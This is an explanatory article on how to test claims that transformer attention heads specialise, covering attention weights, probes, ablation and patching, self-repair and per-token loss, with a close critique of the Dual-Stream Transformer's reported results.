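# Evaluating claims about what attention heads do: loss, probes, downstream tasks, human judgement and circuit analysis

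## Attention heads and what it means to say that one has specialised

A transformer is the neural network design behind almost all current large language models. It takes in text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Each of its layers contains small units called attention heads. For every position in the text, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, gathers information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result at the current position. The original transformer had eight heads in each layer, and a large model today has thousands across all its layers.

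Attention heads get their parameters from training rather than being assigned jobs by engineers, and researchers who examine them afterwards often report that different heads have come to do different things. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer as a translation system, included pictures of attention weights from two heads "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", which means working out what a word like "its" refers to. Researchers have since named more kinds. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists heads for the previous token, for repeated tokens, for rare words, for rejoining split words, and for a bias towards "no" in yes-or-no questions. The best known are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it.

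People want to act on these claims. If one head resolves pronouns, an engineer should be able to predict which sentences the model will get wrong, or change how it handles pronouns by editing only that head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews work in which researchers suppressed toxic output and altered the content of a model's text by intervening on selected heads. Whether such an edit has the intended effect depends on what "this head does X" meant, and the phrase can mean at least four different things.

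### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then uses a table to convert each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer). Each layer adds to that vector, first through its attention heads and then through a feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and every component reads from it and adds its result back in. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating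 each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. So if the stream at the word "she" contains anything about the name "Anna" earlier in the sentence, a head carried it there.

The outputs of the heads in a layer are also added together. Vaswani and colleagues described joining the outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and summing the results. A researcher can therefore subtract one head's contribution without changing the other heads in the same layer. The subtraction does affect later layers, which read the altered sum.

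### One head, step by step

Take the text "Anna phoned Tom because she", with each word as one token, and some head H at work on the position of "she". Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ as H receives it (leaving out a normalisation step). H has four learned matrices. With three of them it computes a query from the current position, $q_i = x_i W_Q$, and a key and a value from every position up to and including the current one, $k_j = x_j W_K$ and $v_j = x_j W_V$. Then:

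$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad h_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at "she" matches the key at word $j$. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. H then averages the values with those weights, and the fourth matrix converts the average back to the width of the residual stream. For all positions at once, and up to that last multiplication, this is the formula that Vaswani and colleagues gave:

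$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Suppose the scores at "she" are 3 for "Anna", 1 for "Tom", 1 for "she" itself and 0 for the other two words. The weights are then about 73% on "Anna", 10% each on "Tom" and "she", and just under 4% each on "phoned" and "because".

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps the scores from getting too large. The dot product of two random 64-entry vectors typically has a size of around 8, and exponentiating scores that large would put nearly all the weight on one token and leave almost no gradient for training.

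The four matrices act only in pairs. The scores depend on $W_Q W_K^\top$, the query-key part of the head, which determines where H attends. H then adds $\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$ to the stream, so $W_V W_O$, the output-value part, determines what H copies from those positions. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable, since one could record the attention weights on one run, hold them fixed on a second, and study the copying by itself.

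Two heads could both put 73% of their weight on "Anna" and have identical attention pictures, even though one copies the name and the other copies only "female, singular". Elhage and colleagues often saw heads of the second kind, which copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. This information helps a model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs.

Attention weights can also mislead about what information a head reads. By the middle layers, the stream at "because" holds more than the word itself. An earlier head may have copied information about Anna there, so a later head that attends to "because" may be reading that information.

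### Loss and perplexity

The usual overall score for a language model is its language-modelling loss. At each position in a test text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, measured in nats.

Suppose the text continues "missed him.", which is three tokens including the full stop, and the model gave these tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25. The three terms are 2.303, 0.693 and 1.386. Their average, the loss, is 1.461 nats.

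Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here $e^{1.461} \approx 4.31$. On average, the model did as well on these tokens as if it had been choosing among 4.31 equally likely options. Predicting every token perfectly would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

### Four claims in one phrase

Textbook accounts of attention tend to be imprecise about what a specialised head does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, explains multiple heads by suggesting that one might learn to look for grammatical structure while another "learns to look for pronouns". Read literally, the phrase describes a head that attends to pronouns, but many readers will take it to mean one that works out whom the pronouns refer to.

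Suppose someone reports that head H resolves pronouns. Given the prompt "Anna phoned Tom because she missed", a decent model gives "him" a high probability as the next word.

The report may be an attention claim, meaning that H puts its largest weight on "Anna" when it processes "she". The evidence is the attention weights, which a researcher reads off over many sentences whose pronouns have known antecedents (the words they refer back to). Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, give such evidence for a small model designed to make heads easier to inspect. One of its heads attends most strongly to the correct antecedent in 48.3% of samples, compared with 25–30% for heads in an ordinary model. They call this coreference accuracy, but it measures where the head attends, and no one has yet checked what it copies.

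The preceding text also doesn't always determine which word a head should attend to. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "it" refers to the chicken, but if the last word is changed to "wide", "it" refers to the road. A left-to-right model has processed the same words in both cases when it reaches "it", so its attention weights there are the same. Whichever noun gets the most weight, the head will be marked wrong on one of the two sentences.

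An information claim, by contrast, is that H's output at "she" contains the fact that the pronoun refers to the first person named and not the second. A researcher checks this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to recover the fact from H's output, and then scoring the probe on new sentences. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the purpose of probes as assessing how much information about a property a representation encodes. H could pass this test without attending to "Anna" if it got the information from "because". It could also pass even if no later layer used its output.

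A behaviour claim is about what the model uses, for example that it handles pronouns worse without H. A researcher can test this by disabling H and measuring the probability of "him" over many such prompts, along with performance on other tasks. If the probability falls, the model was relying on something in H, but that could be the person's identity or gender, or a general grammatical signal whose loss damages pronouns along with everything else. If the probability doesn't fall, the result is also hard to interpret, because some models have backup heads that take over a task when another component fails (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

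The most ambitious reading is an operation claim, that H finds the person the pronoun refers to and passes that person's identity to later layers, which use it. A rival account is that H only copies gender. Both accounts fit heavy attention to "Anna" and a drop in the probability of "him" when H is removed. A successful probe might not distinguish them either, if gender alone was enough to determine the answer in its sentences. Replacing "Anna" with "Maria" should distinguish them, because H's output should change if it copies identity but hardly change if it copies only gender.

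Settling the matter requires evidence about how H selects its target, what it writes and which later components read that output. This evidence comes from circuit analysis, the search for the set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. The distinction matters to anyone planning to edit the model, because removing a gender copier would probably disrupt agreement throughout the text, including in sentences where nobody's identity is in doubt.

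### Removing a head's output, or swapping it

Ablation means replacing a component's output with zero, with an average, or with a value from another input, to see what changes. The choice of replacement can determine the result. Suppose that, along one direction of the residual stream, H writes 6 when the pronoun refers to the first name and 4 when it refers to the second, and that the test prompts are split equally between the two cases.

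| Ablation | What replaces H's output | What goes missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | The difference between 6 and 4, and also the 5 or so that H always contributes |
| Mean | 5 | The difference only |
| Resampled | 6 or 4, from a randomly drawn prompt | The link between H's output and the current prompt |

The later layers learned their weights with roughly 5 always present in the stream. Zeroing H gives them an input unlike anything in training, and the model may then fail on pronouns for unrelated reasons. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning as an activation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how models compensate for ablated components, makes an exception for networks whose training randomly skipped layers, since they were trained with contributions missing. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) says that breaking a behaviour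 by taking the model off-distribution is "uninteresting" for finding the components responsible.

The size of the effect can be considerable. Kerce and Fox tried two replacements for the part of the residual stream that attention writes to in their model. Zeros raised the loss from 2.85 to 3.89, and the embeddings of random tokens raised it to 3.65. (Their text has the random embeddings doing more damage than the zeros, but the numbers run the other way.)

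Mean and resampled ablation delete only what varies across the chosen prompts and keep whatever is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. This helps if the aim is to study pronouns and leave general grammar alone, but it can hide what a head does if the prompts are too alike. If every pronoun had referred to the first name, H would have written 6 every time, the mean would have been 6, and ablating H would have changed nothing.

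The two are not interchangeable either. In the example, the mean is 5, a value that H never produces. Resampling uses only values that occur, but a single draw may happen to match the original, so *The Hydra Effect* averages the effects of many draws.

Activation patching extends resampling by having the experimenter choose the other prompt deliberately. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. The experimenter then measures how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats this for every component of interest.

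The second prompt determines which components the experiment can find. If it mentions the Louvre, the experiment locates components that deal with the landmark. An Italian translation of the same sentence instead locates components that register the language, but it may entirely miss those that recall the fact, since the model may use the same ones in both languages.

One could patch in H's output at the pronoun from "Anna phoned Tom because he missed" and see whether "her" becomes more likely relative to "him". If it does, H carries something that differs between the two prompts. But the prompts differ in both the pronoun and the person it refers to, and one would need further pairs of prompts to separate the two.

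The direction of the swap also matters. Noising puts an activation from the altered prompt into a normal run, which shows whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a normal activation into a run on the altered prompt, which shows whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), which applies these methods to models that score answers, offers both as separate settings and reserves zero ablation for cases with no contrasting pair of inputs.

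Noising and denoising can give different results. If either of two heads is enough for the task, noising one of them changes nothing, while denoising either one restores the answer. If the task needs both heads, noising either one makes the model fail, and denoising only one does not restore the answer.

A component can also be sufficient to restore an answer without performing every step that produces it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Patching in the neuron's activation alone restores the answer, because that activation already reflects what the head copied. Similarly, patching a late head could restore the right pronoun even if an earlier head had resolved the reference.

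## What language-modelling loss shows and hides

Researchers who propose a new model design nearly always report its language-modelling loss, since measuring it takes one pass over a test text and needs no labels. The Dual-Stream Transformer of March 2026 is a good case for examining what we can learn about attention heads from loss, because Kerce and Fox are open about how much they rely on it. They write that their analysis focuses on "language modeling loss and limited probing of head specialization", and they list downstream tasks, human evaluation of generated text and circuit analysis as future work.

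### Two streams and four kinds of mixing

In an ordinary transformer, attention heads and feed-forward networks add their results to the same residual stream, so you can't tell from the sum which component contributed what. Kerce and Fox split the stream into two parts, $x = x_t + x_e$. Only attention heads add to the token stream $x_t$, which starts as the token embeddings, and only feed-forward networks add to the context stream $x_e$, which starts at zero.

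Feed-forward networks take the sum of the two streams as input. Attention heads compute their queries and keys from the same sum, but they compute their values from the token stream alone. A head can therefore use context to choose where to attend, while the content it copies comes from the original tokens and whatever earlier heads have copied.

A stricter version, Frozen-Token-Stream, keeps the token stream fixed at the embeddings and puts everything the model computes into the context stream. This deals with one of the problems with attention weights described earlier. In this version, a head that attends to "because" copies from that word's embedding, so it can't be picking up information about Anna that an earlier head wrote there.

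The second constraint concerns how heads share information. Kerce and Fox divide the stream into equal slices, one per head. In an ordinary transformer, the value and output matrices let every head draw on every slice. The new design offers four options for these matrices, and the same four for the feed-forward networks. With $x_h$ for slice $h$ of the input, $y_k$ for slice $k$ of the output, and eight slices of 64 entries each:

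| Mixing | Formula | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | $y_k = x_k$ | 0 |
| Independent | $y_k = x_k W_k$, with a separate 64 × 64 matrix for each slice | 32,768 |
| Kronecker | $y_k = \sum_h w_{kh}\, x_h$, where each $w_{kh}$ is a single number | 64 |
| Dense | $y_k = \sum_h x_h W_{hk}$, with a 64 × 64 matrix for each pair of slices | 262,144 |

Kerce and Fox recommend the Kronecker option for attention because a person can look through 64 numbers and see how much each slice takes from each of the others. Neither of the middle two options can do everything the other can, although Kerce and Fox present all four as a ladder on which each can approximate anything the previous one can do. Independent mixing can transform the contents of a slice in any linear way but can't combine slices, while Kronecker mixing can combine slices but can only rescale their contents. So a difference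 in loss between the two can't be explained by one being a less constrained version of the other.

### What the constraints cost

The training text was grade-school teaching material in mathematics, science and reading, which Kerce and Fox concede probably makes tidy internal structure easier to learn than ordinary web text would. Their main comparison uses models with a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens, trained for three passes over the data. They give the losses, and the perplexities follow from them:

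| Attention mixing | Feed-forward mixing | Loss (nats) | Perplexity | Added perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | 11.2 | |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 11.9 | 6% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 12.2 | 8% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 13.7 | 22% |

Kerce and Fox report that full independence raises the loss by 8%, or 0.20 nats. A percentage is an awkward unit here because it depends on the baseline loss. The same 0.20 nats would be 11% of 1.80, the dense model's loss in another of their experiments. Loss is a logarithm, so an extra 0.20 nats multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.20} \approx 1.22$ whatever the baseline. More than half of the increase (0.12 nats) comes from constraining the feed-forward networks, not the heads.

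Results from other small models give a rough idea of how much such differences in loss matter. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026), 0.34 nats separates a model with 180 million parameters from a "substantially more capable" one with 650 million. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that, at 150 million parameters, a difference of 0.05 nats goes with one or two percentage points of average accuracy on five benchmarks. These comparisons are loose because the texts and vocabularies differ, but they suggest that Kronecker mixing reduces a model's capability only slightly, while full independence reduces it more substantially.

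The dense baseline already has the split streams, though, so it isn't quite an ordinary transformer. In a separate comparison (8,000 tokens, one pass over the data, Kronecker mixing throughout), the loss was 2.67 with split streams and 2.58 without them, so splitting the stream seems to add another 0.09 nats. Freezing the token stream as well made no real difference (2.66). If the two increases in loss simply add up, which Kerce and Fox didn't test, the recommended design is about 0.15 nats worse than a standard one, or 16% in perplexity.

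Kerce and Fox also removed each stream from a trained model. Zeroing the token stream nearly tripled the perplexity, as described earlier, while zeroing the context stream raised the loss only from 2.85 to 3.12. They conclude that the model relies mainly on the token stream and that the context stream refines it. But the token stream contains the original embeddings as well as everything that all the heads have added, so we can't attribute the result to attention, let alone to any one head.

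They also claim that random embeddings do more damage than zeros in the token stream, and infer that the model needs the specific structure it has learned there. But their own figures show random embeddings doing less damage than zeros (28% against 36%), so the inference rests on a false premise.

### Sharpening the attention

Another experiment multiplies every attention score by a factor $\alpha$ before the softmax, without retraining the model. The head in the earlier example, which put 73% of its weight on "Anna", would put 96% there at $\alpha = 2$ and practically all at $\alpha = 16$. If a model depends on blending information from many tokens, it should fail after this change, but it should still work if each of its heads picks out one token.

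| Mixing (attention / feed-forward) | Loss at $\alpha = 1$ | Loss at $\alpha = 16$ | Added perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense / dense | 1.80 | 2.16 | 43% |
| Kronecker / dense | 1.84 | 2.14 | 35% |
| Independent / dense | 1.87 | 2.38 | 67% |

Kerce and Fox take the lack of a collapse as a sign that the models have learned "discrete algorithms", and attribute the added loss to overconfidence. That may be true, but they also report that attention in the unsharpened models typically spreads over only two or three tokens, so sharpening changes little in many places. An average increase of 0.3 to 0.5 nats could come from slight overconfidence in every prediction or from large errors in a minority that needed blending. Counting how often the model's top guess changes would help distinguish these possibilities.

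### How far to trust the numbers

Some of the losses are inconsistent. The Kronecker model with six heads has a loss of 2.48 in the main comparison, but in an experiment on the number of heads, a Kronecker model with six heads, the same vocabulary size and the same number of passes has a loss of 2.84. The widths differ by less than 1% (516 and 512), which can't plausibly explain a gap six times the size of the increase in loss supposedly caused by Kronecker mixing.

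The frozen-stream Kronecker model with 8,000 tokens likewise has a loss of 2.66 in one table and 1.84 in the sharpening test. Longer training might explain the lower loss, but Kerce and Fox don't say how long they trained the models in the sharpening test. An appendix also lists the same four main losses, to two decimals, under a different stream mode. The areas they quote for the curves of loss against $\alpha$ (97.2 for Kronecker, 99.8 for dense) don't match the tabulated losses, which give about 31 for both.

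Comparisons within one table can survive this, provided that all the runs in it shared a set-up. Comparisons between tables can't.

Kerce and Fox report no repeated runs with different random seeds and no error bars. However, *Straight to Zero* (2025), a study of learning-rate schedules, trained models of 111 million parameters five times per setting and found very little variation in loss, except when a high learning rate was never reduced. So the gaps of 0.06 and 0.20 nats are probably real, but the gap of 0.02 nats between Kronecker and independent attention may not be.

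### Why an average hides what a head does

Even spotless loss figures would say little about individual heads, and the reason is arithmetic. Sort the tokens of a test text into kinds, such as pronouns, digits and the second halves of split words. If kind $k$ makes up a fraction $f_k$ of the text and has average loss $L_k$, then the total loss and any change in it are

$$L = \sum_k f_k L_k, \qquad \Delta L = \sum_k f_k\, \Delta L_k .$$

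The average loss reflects a change to the model only in proportion to how common the affected tokens are. Suppose a head is essential for 1 token in 10,000, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 3 nats. The probability of the right token then falls by a factor of 20, for instance from 0.6 to 0.03, which is a severe failure. But the average loss rises by only $3 / 10{,}000 = 0.0003$ nats. This is 1/200 of the increase caused by Kronecker mixing, and it wouldn't show in a table that gives losses to two decimals.

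The average loss also doesn't show how a change is distributed across tokens. Kronecker mixing raises the average loss by 0.06 nats. That could be 0.06 nats on every token, which no reader of the model's output would notice. It could also be 3 nats on 2% of the tokens and nothing elsewhere, in which case the model has almost lost some ability, or 3 nats on 4% of the tokens, half offset by a small improvement on the rest.

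Each head seems to matter on only a few tokens. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured each head's direct effect, or how much its own output raises the logit of the correct next token. Large direct effects were rare, so for much of their analysis they kept only the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest, to study the head's role rather than noise.

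*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives theoretical grounds for thinking that a model can make a confident mistake on an input while its average loss on that input comes arbitrarily close to zero, because the other tokens in the average dilute the loss from the mistake.

### A small change does not show that a head is idle

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed the heads of an English–French translation model one at a time and measured BLEU, a score for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the part of the model that reads the source sentence changed the score significantly when zeroed, and zeroing four of those 8 improved it.

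The other 88 heads were not all idle. When Michel and his coauthors removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, they could take out only about 20% of the translation model's heads before quality fell sharply. For BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, the figure was about 40%. If most heads had been idle, removing most of them together would not have reduced quality so much. Michel and his coauthors qualify their conclusion accordingly: "most heads are redundant given the rest of the model".

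In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) attached an adjustable gate to each of 48 heads in an English–Russian translation model and added a penalty for every open gate. The model kept 10 of these heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. However, they continued training that part of the model while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over the work of the others. The result shows how few heads a model can manage with after adjustment, but not how many it was using before.

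Voita and her coauthors had already sorted the heads by what they attended to, such as the adjacent word, the verb's subject or the rarest word in the sentence. Heads with recognisable roles like these were pruned last. That order is better evidence of specialisation than the BLEU score alone, but interpreting it also required the attention patterns.

A head can also be useful because it duplicates another. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, proves for a simplified attention layer that spreading a fixed budget over many small heads reduces interference between the relations the layer stores. He suggests that copies of a valuable relation in several heads could cancel noise. Removing one copy would then raise the loss very little, even though every copy performed the same useful function.

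### Self-repair

Redundancy can explain an ablation's small effect without any change in the rest of the model, but other layers often do change in response. *The Hydra Effect* ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses offset about 70% of the drop that the ablation caused in the answer's logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that such compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

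Rushing and Nanda looked for the same thing with single heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \text{DE},$$

where DE is the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is gone, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found it in several families of models, mostly in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied a great deal from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head than with it.

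Perhaps 30% of the repair happens without any other component changing its output. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains, including other components' contributions to the correct logit. With zero ablation, this can raise the correct logit even when the head was helping.

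The effect can be large when several heads contribute to the same task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three heads do much of the copying of the right name. In the intact model, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 2.57, and ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads, which earlier work had identified as backups, compensate. Ablating the three together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. A researcher who ablated heads one by one to list the ones that mattered would miss most of this.

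Cruder damage can trigger the same response. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten retrieval heads in the larger GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from other heads and feed-forward layers contributing more. The study also found repair in a smaller model after storing the weights of such heads at low precision instead of removing the heads.

Researchers disagree about what these measurements mean. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some later components always oppose an earlier one in proportion to its output. When the earlier component fails, they argue, this opposition disappears along with the output, and nothing switches on.

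If a head adds 3 to the right answer's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 1, either a backup or a counterweight could explain the difference. A backup would contribute 0 before the removal and 2 afterwards, taking the total from 3 to 2. A counterweight would contribute −2 before the removal and 0 afterwards, taking the total from 1 to 0.

To distinguish counterweights from dormant backups, Ahmad and his coauthors weakened the signal in steps. They used true-or-false judgements in four models and tracked 81 later directions, mostly individual neurons. Of these, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of the 68 acted as counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well, which is evidence against components that switch on only past a threshold. In GPT-2 small, on the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads they could test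 behaved as counterweights. This fits poorly with the picture of dormant backups in Gong and colleagues, and the question is still open.

How to interpret a small change in loss after ablating a head depends on why the change is small. If backup heads take over, the change understates what the head contributes in the intact model. If counterweights were cancelling the head's effect, its net contribution really was small, but it would still be wrong to list the head as idle.

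### A large change does not show that a head is specialised

If removing a head sharply raises the loss, the model relies on that head, or at least on the residual stream containing its usual output. But a claim that the head is specialised compares its role in one function with its role in others, and the average loss doesn't separate functions. Removing a head that all the model's predictions rely on will raise the average loss more than removing a true specialist, because it affects every term in the sum.

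In *Focusing on Language*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) searched three multilingual models for heads that matter for particular languages, and also found some that ranked high for every language. In Aya-23-8B, these were about 1% of all heads. Switching them off lowered the average quality score of the model's news summaries from 78.5 to 66.2 and sometimes made the model produce repetitive or meaningless text. Switching off the same number of random heads lowered the score only to 77.7.

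Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, found a similar division in Llama 2 by tracing which components contributed to each prediction. Heads that attend to the previous token and heads that join the pieces of split words mattered for all kinds of predictions. Other components were active only on particular material, such as code or multilingual text. Ranking heads by how much average loss rises when they are removed would tend to put the first group at the top and the second far down the list.

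### Loss as a measure of whole models

Loss is still a reasonable measure of how good a model is overall. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of different sizes, trained with different methods for getting more out of limited data. When it plotted their performance on other tasks against their loss, all the runs fell on a single curve. The 0.06-nat difference in loss is therefore a reasonable first answer to whether the Dual-Stream design seriously harms a language model.

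Models with practically the same loss can perform differently on other tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models on artificial text whose true probabilities they knew, so they could tell when the loss had reached its minimum. Accuracy on other tasks kept improving after that point. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with practically the same loss. The datasets were simplified, and the authors note that models trained on real text don't yet get so close to the minimum.

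A model's loss can even rise while its abilities improve. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports models whose loss on held-out text rose late in training while their multiple-choice scores kept improving. A multiple-choice score depends only on which answer the model gives the highest probability. If the loss on the right answer rises from 2 to 3 nats and the loss on the wrong one from 2.5 to 4, the model has become worse at predicting both, but it favours the right answer more strongly because the gap between the losses has grown from 0.5 to 1 nat.

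Models can perform similarly while using different internal mechanisms, which is more troubling for claims about heads. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in the random seed. On the same task, one run reached 99% accuracy and another 97%. A single head was enough to carry the answer in one of these two runs, while the smallest sufficient set they found in the other had five heads.

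Attention patterns also vary between runs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained small models up to 50 times and looked for each head's closest match in the other runs. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. So two designs with nearly the same loss may still divide the work among their heads differently. A gap in loss between a Dual-Stream model and an ordinary one is also not evidence that their heads differ.

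### Splitting the loss by kind of text

Since averaging is what hides a head's function, one remedy is to average less. Liu, Song and colleagues did this by language. They first scored every head by how strongly the loss on Wikipedia text in a given language responded to turning that head up or down, counting only cases where turning it up would help. For each language they took the top 2% of heads, leaving out those that mattered everywhere. Then they switched these heads off and measured perplexity in that language again. Four of their results, with the added loss worked out from the perplexities:

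| Model and language | Intact | Random heads off | Language's own heads off | Added loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya-23-8B, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 | 0.16 |
| Aya-23-8B, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B, Vietnamese | 5.14 | 5.20 | 8.91 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 | 0.78 |

In a mixed test text that was 2% Chinese, the 0.49 nats would have added only about 0.01 nats to the average loss, and the increase would probably have been overlooked.

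The table shows only that these heads matter for their own languages. The evidence for specialisation comes from a second step, in which the authors switched off each language's heads in turn and measured perplexity in all the others. For almost every language, perplexity rose most when its own heads were switched off. If the heads had been important in general, switching them off would have raised perplexity sharply across languages.

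Liu, Song and their coauthors picked heads because the loss in a language was sensitive to them, then used the loss in that language as the test, which makes a positive result somewhat more likely. The random heads are also an easy comparison, since most heads matter little for anything. A harder comparison would use heads that do as much damage overall when disabled but that the method assigns to another language, and the grid partly provides this comparison. The result also doesn't show what operation the heads perform. Heads that Chinese text depends on might recognise the script, assemble characters from several tokens or keep the model from drifting into English, and perplexity by language can't distinguish between these.

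One can also split the loss into single tokens. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares a correct and an incorrect version of a prompt and marks in advance the pivotal tokens that should make the difference. A model that gets the right answer for the right reason should assign the incorrect version a lower probability, and most of the gap should come from the pivotal tokens. If most of it comes from other tokens, the model is responding to something other than what the test was meant to examine.

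The same idea would suit the pronoun head in the Dual-Stream model, for which Kerce and Fox report where it attends but not how it affects prediction. One could remove the head and record how much the loss rises on "him" in "Anna phoned Tom because she missed him", and on all the other tokens, over many such sentences. If the head resolves pronouns, most of the increase should be on words like "him". If the loss rises just as much on "because" and the full stop, the head was doing something more general.

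## Attention patterns and probes

Kerce and Fox base their case for specialised heads on attention weights. They use one score for how much a model's heads differ from one another, and another for how often a head attends to the word a pronoun refers to.

### How much the heads differ

For each head $h$, Kerce and Fox average the attention weights over their evaluation samples, which gives a vector $a_h$. Their specialisation index for a model with $H$ heads is the mean cosine distance between these vectors:

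$$\text{Specialisation} = \frac{1}{H(H-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(1-\frac{a_i \cdot a_j}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a_j\rVert}\right)$$

The index is 0 if all the heads have the same average pattern and 1 if no two patterns overlap. In models of equal width, it rose from 0.42 with 4 heads to 0.85 with 16. The entropy of the attention weights fell over the same range, meaning each head concentrated on fewer tokens.

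| Heads | Index | Entropy | Index predicted from entropy alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.42 | 3.2 | 0.42 (fitted) |
| 6 | 0.51 | 2.9 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 2.3 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 0.81 |

Kerce and Fox take the rise as a sign that the heads learn more discrete operations. But averaging over samples removes whatever depends on content. In "Anna phoned Tom because she", the antecedent is the first word, and in "Yesterday the neighbours saw Anna before she", it is the fifth. If a head always attended to the antecedent, its average pattern would be spread over all the positions where antecedents occur. A head that always attended to the subject of the verb would have a similar average pattern, so the index would rate the two as near duplicates. Yet it gives the maximum distance to a pair of heads that attend one token back and two tokens back, although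 neither responds to content.

The index also rises whenever attention becomes sharper, because narrow patterns overlap less than broad ones. Suppose each head spreads its weight evenly over $m$ positions picked at random out of $n$. Two such heads share $m^2/n$ positions on average, so their cosine similarity is about $m/n$ and the expected index is $1 - m/n$. An entropy of 3.2 nats corresponds to an even spread over $e^{3.2} \approx 24.5$ positions. Setting $n$ to 42.3 makes the formula match the model with four heads, and the last column of the table gives its predictions for the others. Heads that attended to random positions would produce about nine-tenths of the rise just by becoming sharper. (Kerce and Fox don't give the unit of entropy. If it is bits, the figure is about seven-tenths.) The calculation is crude because real attention isn't random and the index uses averaged patterns,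 but any claim based on the index should start from a baseline like this one.

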